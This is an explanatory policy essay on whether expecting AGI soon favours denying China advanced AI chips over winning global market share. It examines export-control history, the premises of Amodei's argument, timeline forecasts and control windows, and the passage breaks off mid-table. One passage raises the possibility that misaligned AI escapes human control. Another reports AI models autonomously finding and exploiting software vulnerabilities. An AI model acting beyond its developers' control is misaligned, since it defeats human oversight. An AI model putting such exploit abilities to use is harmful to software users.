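# Does expecting AGI soon favour denying China AI chips over winning global market share?

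## What chip denial and market share mean, and where US policy stands

Advanced AI chips are processors that do the large amounts of arithmetic that artificial intelligence (AI) requires. American firms design most of the best ones, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China. US officials, companies and analysts disagree about how far those restrictions should go. Some want to prevent China from getting the chips or the means of making them. Others want US firms to sell as widely as possible, so that other countries, perhaps including China, build their AI on American technology.

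Much of this disagreement is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. A timeline is a belief about when AGI or another named milestone will arrive, best given as probabilities for different dates. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a short primer from the International Center for Law & Economics, treats timing as central to the debate. If "transformative" AI (a looser milestone than AGI) is two or three years away, the controls could limit China during the years that matter. If it is a decade or more away, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, and US firms will have given up the revenue from selling chips there for nothing.

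### What an AI chip does and who makes it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Building a model and using it both consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few multiplications at a time, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar chip, does many thousands in parallel. Companies link thousands of these chips in data centres, and the computing power they provide is called compute.

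AI developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. In training, they run text, code and other data through a model and adjust its weights to improve its outputs. Training a leading model can occupy a large cluster for months. In experiments, researchers train and test smaller models to find out which ideas deserve a full-scale run. Inference is running a finished model to answer queries or carry out tasks, and the compute it needs grows with the number of users. Sam Winter-Levy, in a 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, points out that inference may in some cases need fewer cutting-edge chips than training does. A country short of the best chips might therefore still run a respectable AI service at home or sell one abroad.

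No country makes these chips alone. The firms that matter most for the policy debate are these:

- Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used AI chips and the software for programming them.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips that Nvidia designs.
- ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and it alone makes the type that prints the finest patterns.
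- Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, designs the Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.
- SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures chips for Huawei without ASML's best machines, which the Dutch government does not let it buy.

The foreign direct product rule lets Washington regulate a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with Dutch machines. It extends US licence requirements to goods made abroad using US technology or software. When a licence is required, the seller needs the Commerce Department's permission to ship, which the department may refuse.

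The regulations also have to define "advanced", which they do mainly by total processing performance. This is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 989 × 16, or 15,800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department set the threshold at 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Denying China "advanced chips" therefore always involves choosing where to draw a line on a scale, and the line has moved several times.

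### Two policies and three separate questions

Chip denial means preventing Chinese firms from getting advanced AI chips, using them through the cloud, or obtaining the tools to make them. A market-share strategy, which its supporters often call diffusion, means selling US chips, cloud services and models as widely as possible so that other countries come to depend on them. The Foundation for American Innovation, for instance, argues for a global strategy covering the "full stack", from chips to the applications that run on them.

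Put that way, the policies look like opposites. They are opposites only on some questions, and the debate tends to run three questions together.

One question is whether to sell chips to China. Denying China chips and winning market share conflict directly here, at least for those who count China among the markets worth winning, because each chip sold to a Chinese data centre gives Nvidia revenue and a Chinese AI developer compute. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported, but considers licences for somewhat older chips case by case.

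Another question is whether to rent compute to Chinese firms. A developer in Beijing can train a model on chips it doesn't own by paying for time on a machine in Malaysia and using it over the internet. Because no chip enters China, US rules, which dealt with physical shipments, left this route largely open for years. A November 2026 rule narrowed it, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

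Sales to third countries, such as India, Brazil or the Gulf monarchies, involve China indirectly. The buyer might resell the chips or rent them to Chinese customers, or let Chinese spies near them. If the US government refuses the sale, the buyer might turn to Huawei instead.

A government can refuse chips to China and promote them everywhere else without contradicting itself, and this is roughly what the United States says it is doing. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which pairs the new limits on Chinese access with a commitment to the global adoption of American technology. The bureau now writes "super intelligence" where most people write "AI", so the phrase in the title is not a forecast. The Institute for Progress'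 *America's AI Exports Program* (2026) covers a separate programme to promote exports. Expecting AGI soon may therefore bear on whether to sell or rent chips to China, but it has little bearing on whether Nvidia should sell to India.

The policies do conflict in part, because chips sold to other countries can end up in China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have done so. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports by value from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some gap is normal, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers. They are therefore better evidence of rerouting than of the exact number of AI chips involved. Still, stopping such leakage means burdening some buyers who are not Chinese. The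 November rule does this by adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Controls can also put customers off by making American supply look unreliable. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) treat the episode as proof that the producing state can withdraw access within days, even from allies. A market-share strategy aims to make buyers depend on US technology, and buyers who have noticed this may look for a second supplier.

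### Control, diffusion and leverage

The best overview of the positions is still Winter-Levy's from December 2024, which is based on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and academics in several countries. It describes three approaches to US exports of AI technology, though Winter-Levy admits that the groupings are crude.

Supporters of control would confine the most advanced chips, data centres and model weights to a small group of allies: Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, probably Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and perhaps some other democracies. They would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Their reasoning draws heavily on a widely read memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected breakthroughs within a few years that would shift the global balance of power. If AI is about to become that important,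 a data centre in a half-friendly country is a liability, because the host could steal the model weights or seize the building. Some supporters also cite safety, arguing that the more countries join the race to advanced AI, the less room any of them has for careful testing.

Supporters of diffusion think trying to contain the technology is futile and harmful. They want US firms to establish themselves abroad quickly, while customers are still choosing, because moving software from one cloud service to another is expensive. They also warn that controls can create competitors. US restrictions on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow, and countries that cannot buy American chips have a reason to do business with Chinese firms instead. Few supporters of diffusion reject all hardware controls, and some accept limited ones while stressing the drawbacks. Nearly all oppose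 controls on software.

Winter-Levy describes a middle approach called leverage, which treats access to chips as something to trade, country by country. Washington might ask a buyer to guard model weights properly, report AI incidents or keep a register of its chips. It might also ask for things unrelated to AI, such as military basing rights or a vote at the United Nations. A deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 came close to this pattern, with G42 reportedly selling its stakes in Chinese firms and removing its Huawei equipment. The difficulty is judging how much the chips are worth to a buyer, since a government will settle for minor concessions if it undervalues them and lose the customer if it overvalues them. The bargaining also takes time that US companies say they do not have.

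According to Winter-Levy, advocates of control and advocates of diffusion often disagree because they have different expectations about timing. Those who favour control tend to think that startling breakthroughs are near and could suddenly give whoever gets there first a lead in power over everyone else. On that assumption, even briefly delaying a rival may be worthwhile. Those who favour diffusion more often compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that takes decades to spread through economies and armies. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have argued that such technologies shift the balance of power slowly, by raising productivity across many industries. If so, how well a country adopts the technology matters much more than whether it invents it first.

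This observation is about which beliefs people hold together, and it doesn't show that one justifies the other. Chipmakers would like to sell more chips regardless of when AGI arrives, and a person can worry about stolen model weights without expecting AGI this decade. The article is also mainly about third countries. In 2024 the restrictions on China were the background to the debate, and the open question was how to treat countries such as the Gulf states. Applying the same pairing to China is a further step, but others have taken it. An article from Brookings, another Washington think tank, argues that a blockade of high-end chips might have made sense if superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks) was imminent and only the United States had the chips to reach it.

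### US policy from October 2022 to December 2026

Policy has changed direction more than once, and people on both sides of the argument often appeal to rules that no longer apply. The main steps are these:

- October 2022: the Commerce Department restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and bars Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants.
- October 2023: the department revises the performance thresholds and extends the chip restrictions to several other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.
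- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule.
- December 2025: President Trump decides to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in China.
- November 2026: a new rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant compute to companies with headquarters in China.
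- December 2026: Congress considers adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill.

The original rule restricted only chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for the Chinese market. The US responded in 2023 by basing the thresholds mainly on performance.

Despite its name, the diffusion rule was meant to regulate the spread of AI chips, not simply to encourage it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it split the world into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, were still denied the chips. All other countries could receive most shipments, but chips for very large clusters faced extra scrutiny or, for the largest clusters, a ban. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted bitterness in Poland and the Baltic states,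 NATO members placed in this middle group.

This rule ended in practice in May 2025, which many accounts give as the date of its repeal. The government formally removed most of it only through the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm sees a long-term but uneven trend towards tighter controls since 2022. The H200 decision was the clearest move towards looser ones.

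Expectations about AGI explain only part of this record. The Brookings article attributes the 2023 revisions and the diffusion rule to the belief that superintelligence might be a few years off. But the first controls came out in October 2022, before OpenAI set off that wave of speculation by releasing ChatGPT at the end of November. The latest push in Congress is also partly a response to scandal. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates thought new chip laws were more likely after news of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a person suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, a suspicion Huang disputes.

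The three bills would write much of chip denial into statute, where a president could not undo it alone. Faisal (2026) describes them in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it covers remote access. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

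On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three measures to the defence bill. According to Faisal, this was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of Brookings, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), expects that Trump will have to sign the bill with almost anything in it, because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 per cent. As of 5 December none of the three was law.

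## How to state the argument from short timelines so that it can be tested

Lawmakers can vote for these bills for many reasons, including anger at Nvidia or a belief that AGI is close and that chips will decide who gets it first. The clearest statement of that belief as an argument is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policy he recommends, which is a good reason to check each step of his argument.

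### Amodei's argument of January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just released models that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to train. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently, but Amodei drew the opposite conclusion.

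The argument starts from the falling cost of training. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, and Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of any given quality was falling about fourfold a year. A model made a year after its American rivals should therefore cost about a quarter as much. DeepSeek's model was also weaker than those rivals, which Amodei thought accounted for a further factor of two. On those figures, a model that cost an eighth as much as its rivals would have been normal progress. Companies use such savings to train smarter models, spending as much as before or more, so the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising.

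From there Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several US companies would have that many chips. China could not make enough good ones in time, so it would have to get them from abroad, and smugglers who can hide a billion dollars of trade would struggle to hide ten billion. If China got the chips anyway, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might take a commanding lead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last because AI can help to build better AI. Amodei concluded that well-enforced export controls would do more than anything else to determine which outcome came about,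 because nothing else could keep millions of chips out of China.

Amodei forecast these dates in January 2025 and has since shifted to slightly later ones. A year later, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" might come in as little as one to two years (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, forecasts transformative AI by 2028. The milestone is also slightly higher than AGI, which only has to match skilled people. Neither point weakens the argument, which works the same way for any date that is close enough.

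### The six premises

Amodei did not weigh what US firms would earn by selling to China, or compare controls with other policies such as an agreement to slow down. A complete argument has to do both. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. A short window: AGI, or some other decisive capability, will arrive soon, and it is still open who will be ahead when it does.
2. A decisive lead: whoever is ahead at that point can turn the lead into lasting economic, military or political dominance.
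3. Compute as the bottleneck: China cannot keep up, or use AI on a large scale, without many more advanced chips than it would have under tight controls.
4. Controls that work within the window: chip denial would cut China's compute by enough, and early enough, to affect who is ahead.
5. A later or smaller payoff from market share: whatever the United States would gain by selling chips to China would come after the window closes, or would be worth less than the lead.
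6. No better third option: no other policy, such as a pause in AI development or an agreement with China, would do better once the dangers of each are counted.

The conclusion that the United States should deny China advanced chips also depends on the assumption that an American lead would be better than a Chinese or a shared one. Amodei defends this assumption by citing the Chinese government's human rights record and its aggression abroad. Most people in the US debate agree, though readers in other countries may not.

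### Why the argument needs every premise

To see whether a premise matters, imagine that it is false and the other five are true, and ask whether denial still makes sense.

Suppose first that the window is long, with AGI arriving in 2042 and Chinese factories matching Nvidia's suppliers by 2036. Chips that Washington withheld in 2027 would have been scrap years before anyone built AGI, so the controls would have cut China's compute too early. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, thinks the restrictions will help China win in the long run unless AI does something important soon.

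A short timeline supplies only part of this first premise. It sets the date after which denying China chips can no longer change who is ahead, but the premise also requires that denial could change this before then. It could not if Chinese developers would trail by several years even with all the Nvidia chips they could buy, or if they already have the chips they need.

The second premise fails if a lead has little value. For example, a US company might build AGI in 2028 and a Chinese company might follow eight months later, without the United States gaining a lasting advantage in between. Denial would then have produced only an eight-month lead. Amodei claimed only that a temporary lead might become durable. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic predicts that an advantage in compute will compound into a durable lead in AI, but it also warns against calling the competition a race, because there is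 no finish line after which one side has won.

Amodei's cost figures show how the third premise could fail. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. If the cost of training a given model falls fourfold a year, a country with an eleventh of the compute can train the same model once costs have fallen elevenfold. That takes ln 11 ÷ ln 4, or about 1.7 years, even if its compute does not grow. This rough estimate assumes that Chinese engineers find the same savings as quickly as American ones. But it suggests that a shortage of chips would delay China rather than shut it out, and by about the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for as a lead. Copying could shorten the delay. Anthropic says that Chinese developers already use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs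 of US models and train their own on them, a technique called distillation. If decisive capability is a fixed level that China can reach a year or two late, how much the third premise supports the argument depends on the second.

The fourth premise can be true of one control and false of another. If AGI were 15 months away and Congress banned the sale of chipmaking machines tomorrow, Chinese factories would keep running the machines they have, and the ban might not reduce their output until after AGI had arrived. The online essay *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that if timelines are short, it is already too late. After a discussion with readers, its author conceded that controls on exporting the chips themselves probably would matter.

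The closer AGI is, the fewer controls can take effect before it arrives, so a shorter timeline can also weaken the case for denial. Someone who moves their forecast from 2040 to 2030 has more reason to favour denial, while someone who moves it from 2030 to next summer may have less.

The fifth premise would be false if selling chips helped the United States keep its lead within the window. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the US market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, so firms shut out of foreign markets will have less to reinvest. It cites a $5.5 billion financial hit that Nvidia reported from new restrictions in 2025. If lost Chinese sales slowed Nvidia's next chip by a year, denial would hold back American developers as well as Chinese ones. The restrictions did cost Nvidia money, but the figure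 doesn't show that Nvidia cut its research. ITIF's argument also fits poorly with the record of US makers of chipmaking equipment. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, found that the first 24 months of controls were among the best ever for these companies, because other customers made up for the lost sales within a few quarters.

The sixth premise could fail even if the first five are true. If nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, the United States might win the race and lose control of what it had built. An agreement with China to slow down could then be the better policy, if both sides could trust it. Supporters of denial take this possibility seriously. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman examine several possible futures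 in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the one that most favours strict controls, superintelligence is within reach, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing to get there. Even then, they call an agreement on mutual restraint a plausible move, though a fragile one.

The argument can be weaker than it feels, because it needs all six premises to be true and being sure that AGI is near settles only half of one. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all six would be true only about 26 per cent of the time. In fact the chances are linked. A government may also sensibly act on a 26 per cent chance when the stakes are high.

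### The date of AGI and the speed of progress after it

People who argue from short timelines often fail to separate when AGI will arrive from how quickly AI will improve afterwards. The second premise depends mostly on the speed of that improvement.

If AI keeps improving at today's pace after AGI, a rival six months behind is missing six months of improvements. If AI systems take over the research and progress becomes ten times faster, the same six-month lag equals five years of progress at today's pace. So someone who expects AGI in 2036 followed by a tenfold speed-up has more reason to think a lead would be decisive than someone who expects AGI in 2028 and no speed-up.

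METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has already gathered some evidence about speed by examining Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

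A doubling in the pace of AI progress could lead to very different futures. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if each speed-up makes the next one faster, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If the pace instead stays at double, a rival six months behind is behind by what used to be a year of progress, which is a serious handicap but a smaller one than some countries have recovered from.

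### Whether a distant AGI is a reason to sell

If AGI is far off, the first premise no longer holds, and one argument for denying China chips fails. That does not by itself justify selling them. Anyone who favours selling still has to show that it does more good than harm.

*If superintelligence isn't imminent*, a Brookings commentary from February 2026, tries to do that, though its title suggests that the timeline settles the matter. It defends President Trump's H200 decision on three grounds. First, progress in AI has reached a plateau and leading models have become commodities that differ mainly in price and ease of use, so there is less of a lead to protect. Second, controls shut US suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese firms. Third, the controls don't work very well, since DeepSeek and Alibaba have built highly capable models despite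 them, and the Chinese developer Zhipu built its GLM-5 entirely on domestic chips.

The policy Brookings defends is also narrower than unrestricted sales. The H200 licences limit sales to China to half of what US customers buy, and they require sellers to check who the buyers are. The argument depends on a presumption that trade is normal and that restricting it needs a special reason. That is a respectable view, but a supporter of controls could as easily presume that a government shouldn't strengthen a rival unless it has a special reason to.

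AI progress has not reached a plateau, so the first of the three reasons no longer holds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves against four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's combined index of capabilities, beating the previous record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was above a trend that had already steepened since late 2024. The same month a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and independent mathematicians verified the proof by computer, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Fast progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is imminent, but the case for selling the H200 now has to rest on the market and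 on the weakness of the controls.

Those reasons may be good, and they could hold whatever the date of AGI. Brookings takes its question about superintelligence from Sullivan and Feldman, whose scenarios show that the answer alone settles little about export controls. In one future they imagine, there is no superintelligence, breakthroughs are hard to copy, and China is racing to make them. Export controls remain valuable there because they slow China down. In another, superintelligence is within reach but easy to copy. If copying is easy because China has a working substitute for American chips, they expect chip controls to be essentially useless.

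A long timeline might even favour stricter controls on some exports. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the technology analyst Ben Thompson would drop the controls on finished chips and tighten those on the equipment for making the best ones. This makes sense for someone who expects AGI in the late 2030s, because a chip sold in 2027 will be obsolete by then, while a machine sold in 2027 may have helped China learn to build a chip industry. Expecting AGI in 2028 favours the opposite policy.

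### The case for denial without AGI

The October 2022 controls could be justified without predicting when AGI would arrive. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes them as designed to throttle China's AI ambitions. According to Brookings, Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, traces them to the National Security Council's judgement that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. A government can hold that view while worrying only about what AI can already do.

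Anthropic expects transformative AI soon, but its 2028 paper contains most of the material for such a case. It says that the Chinese military buys commercially developed AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for cyberattacks. In Xinjiang, security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to watch people on a scale that human officers could not manage. Anthropic also describes its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Engineers who used it to defend Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

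The argument is that China's government already uses AI in harmful ways, that more compute would let it do more of this, and that preventing the harm is worth the lost sales. This depends on the controls working, but not on a decisive lead or a window. Its weakest step is the claim that more compute would lead to more harm.

Some of the harm takes very little compute. Bogaart and colleagues report an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of Firefox by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users and working out how to attack the flaws they repaired. This cost about $1,000 per version. Export controls cannot take that ability away from Chinese hackers or anyone else. Compute matters more for how many such attacks a government can run at once, how many cameras and messages it can analyse, and how good the next model is. Nathan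 Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, thinks much of the effect of controls, if they work, would be that China could run much less AI.

Chips sold to civilian companies can still help China's army if it adopts models from companies such as DeepSeek, as Anthropic says it does. A supporter of sales might propose licences that exclude military buyers, as the H200 rules try to do. These would help if the army trained its own models, but they wouldn't stop it from adopting models that civilian companies trained on the chips. This strengthens the case for denying chips to those companies, even for someone who expects no AGI this century. But the harm prevented depends on how much compute is withheld, so a supporter of denial has to weigh it against lost revenue and the other drawbacks of controls, and can't claim that a decisive lead outweighs them all.

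## Which date and which window to use

Anyone who relies on a decisive lead has to say when the race will be decided. "AGI soon" is too vague, because it could mean an AI that takes over research at OpenAI next year or one that has transformed China's army by 2032. A ban on chip sales could come too late to affect the first but early enough to affect the second. A usable forecast needs a specific milestone, probabilities for several dates, and an accompanying estimate of how long a given policy could still change the outcome.

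### Naming the milestone

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several things people may mean by timelines, including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, an effect in the physical world, the moment AI takes over AI research, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change how things turn out. A chip policy has to work before something like the point of no return. Nobody can observe that point directly, so forecasters mostly predict abilities instead.

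The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses three such milestones. An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as existing roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive while AI is still poor at many other jobs, but it might soon build an AI that is good at them.

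Economic and military effects may come later still. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defines AGI on the blog Astral Codex Ten as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027. According to a reader's summary in the comments, he gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives regulation as the main reason for a long gap between AGI and its use in those jobs. The main reason for a short gap is that AGI could do the installation work that slows companies down when they adopt new software. If dominance comes from using AI throughout an economy, the window stays open for years after AGI, and a country needs chips to run AI throughout that time.

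Anthropic expects military effects to come much faster. It says a government could field a new ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating a drone swarm, within weeks of a model acquiring it. This is plausible for cyberattacks but less so for drones, because they have to be built first.

### The forecasts in late 2026

In November, many forecasters brought their dates forward after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) describes the new mood among experts, including the forecasting group Sentinel. OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, who in October 2025 called the date "plausible". Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations,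 is more cautious and makes the date depend on whether bigger models trained on more data and compute keep getting better at a predictable rate.

| Who | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; a surprise if nothing close to it exists by the end of 2028 |
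| Sentinel, in Croxton | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| OpenAI, in Ammon News | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Anthropic | Transformative AI | By 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, in Mowshowitz | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Segal | Superintelligence | Possible in three to five years, but "not a given" |

Lifland and colleagues got their dates mostly by extending recent trends to the level of a superhuman researcher. The trend in AI's research taste (roughly, its judgement about which experiments are worth running) gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI multiplies their work give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November, gives February 2027, or a later date if the runs must also match a slower pace in May.

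These methods agree fairly well, but several use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters were also very surprised, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up this large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. They have not settled why their model was wrong, and it could now be wrong in the other direction.

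The case for later dates is mostly about bottlenecks. Segal expects that progress will need new kinds of models and new breakthroughs, whose timing nobody can predict. In February 2026 Eli Lifland, the lead author of the November update, still put the median date for full automation of coding in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow AI progress unless AI did more of the research. Lifland has since abandoned the early-2030s date. The reasoning is still sound, because AI companies can't keep multiplying their spending forever, but it matters less if AI is now doing the work that additional researchers would have done.

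The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. That assumption is getting weaker. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model and imposing a 14-day wait on AI self-improvement. A two-week delay hardly affects a forecast for 2027, but a long pause by several companies would push the dates back.

### How earlier forecasts fared

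In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI taking over AI research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later, though many readers took the scenario as a firm prediction for 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of the possibilities.

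By that standard AI 2027 has done well. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. Scores on a standard coding test were well short, at 74.5 per cent in mid-2025 against a predicted 85, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent relied on benchmarks and data-centre construction, while AI's boost to research, which drives the scenario, was only 17 per cent of what it predicted. That was a good objection at the time, but by November Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution to the pace of progress, the measure that had lagged most, five months ahead of the scenario. That measure is among the hardest for outsiders to check.

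The same forecasters first moved their dates later and then moved them earlier again. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had slipped to late 2029, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by December AI would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Seven weeks later, when a new model had already reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called this prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

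Like Cotra, most people underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. The heads of AI companies expected progress slightly too soon, and what they predicted in six months tended to take between six and 18.

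Their record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September came true. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code. But five forecasts is a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions. It also marks each one right or wrong on its deadline, so a forecast that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does.

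For chip policy, an error of a year matters much less than an error of 20. In September 2026, OpenAI restated its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, 18 months ahead of that date. As a crude test, if the target slips as much as Todd found such statements slipping, the automated researcher will arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. Amodei's range of 2026 or 2027 has one year left.

### When a policy can still change the outcome

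Each policy has its own window. Let T be the date when decisive capability arrives, D the date when a control starts to cut China's compute by enough to matter, and S the date when China's own chips make up for what the control withholds. The control can affect who is ahead only if T falls in the window between D and S. The chance of that is the probability that T comes before S, minus the probability that T comes before D.

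Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Chance that decisive capability has arrived by the end of | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short forecast | 35% | 75% | 90% |
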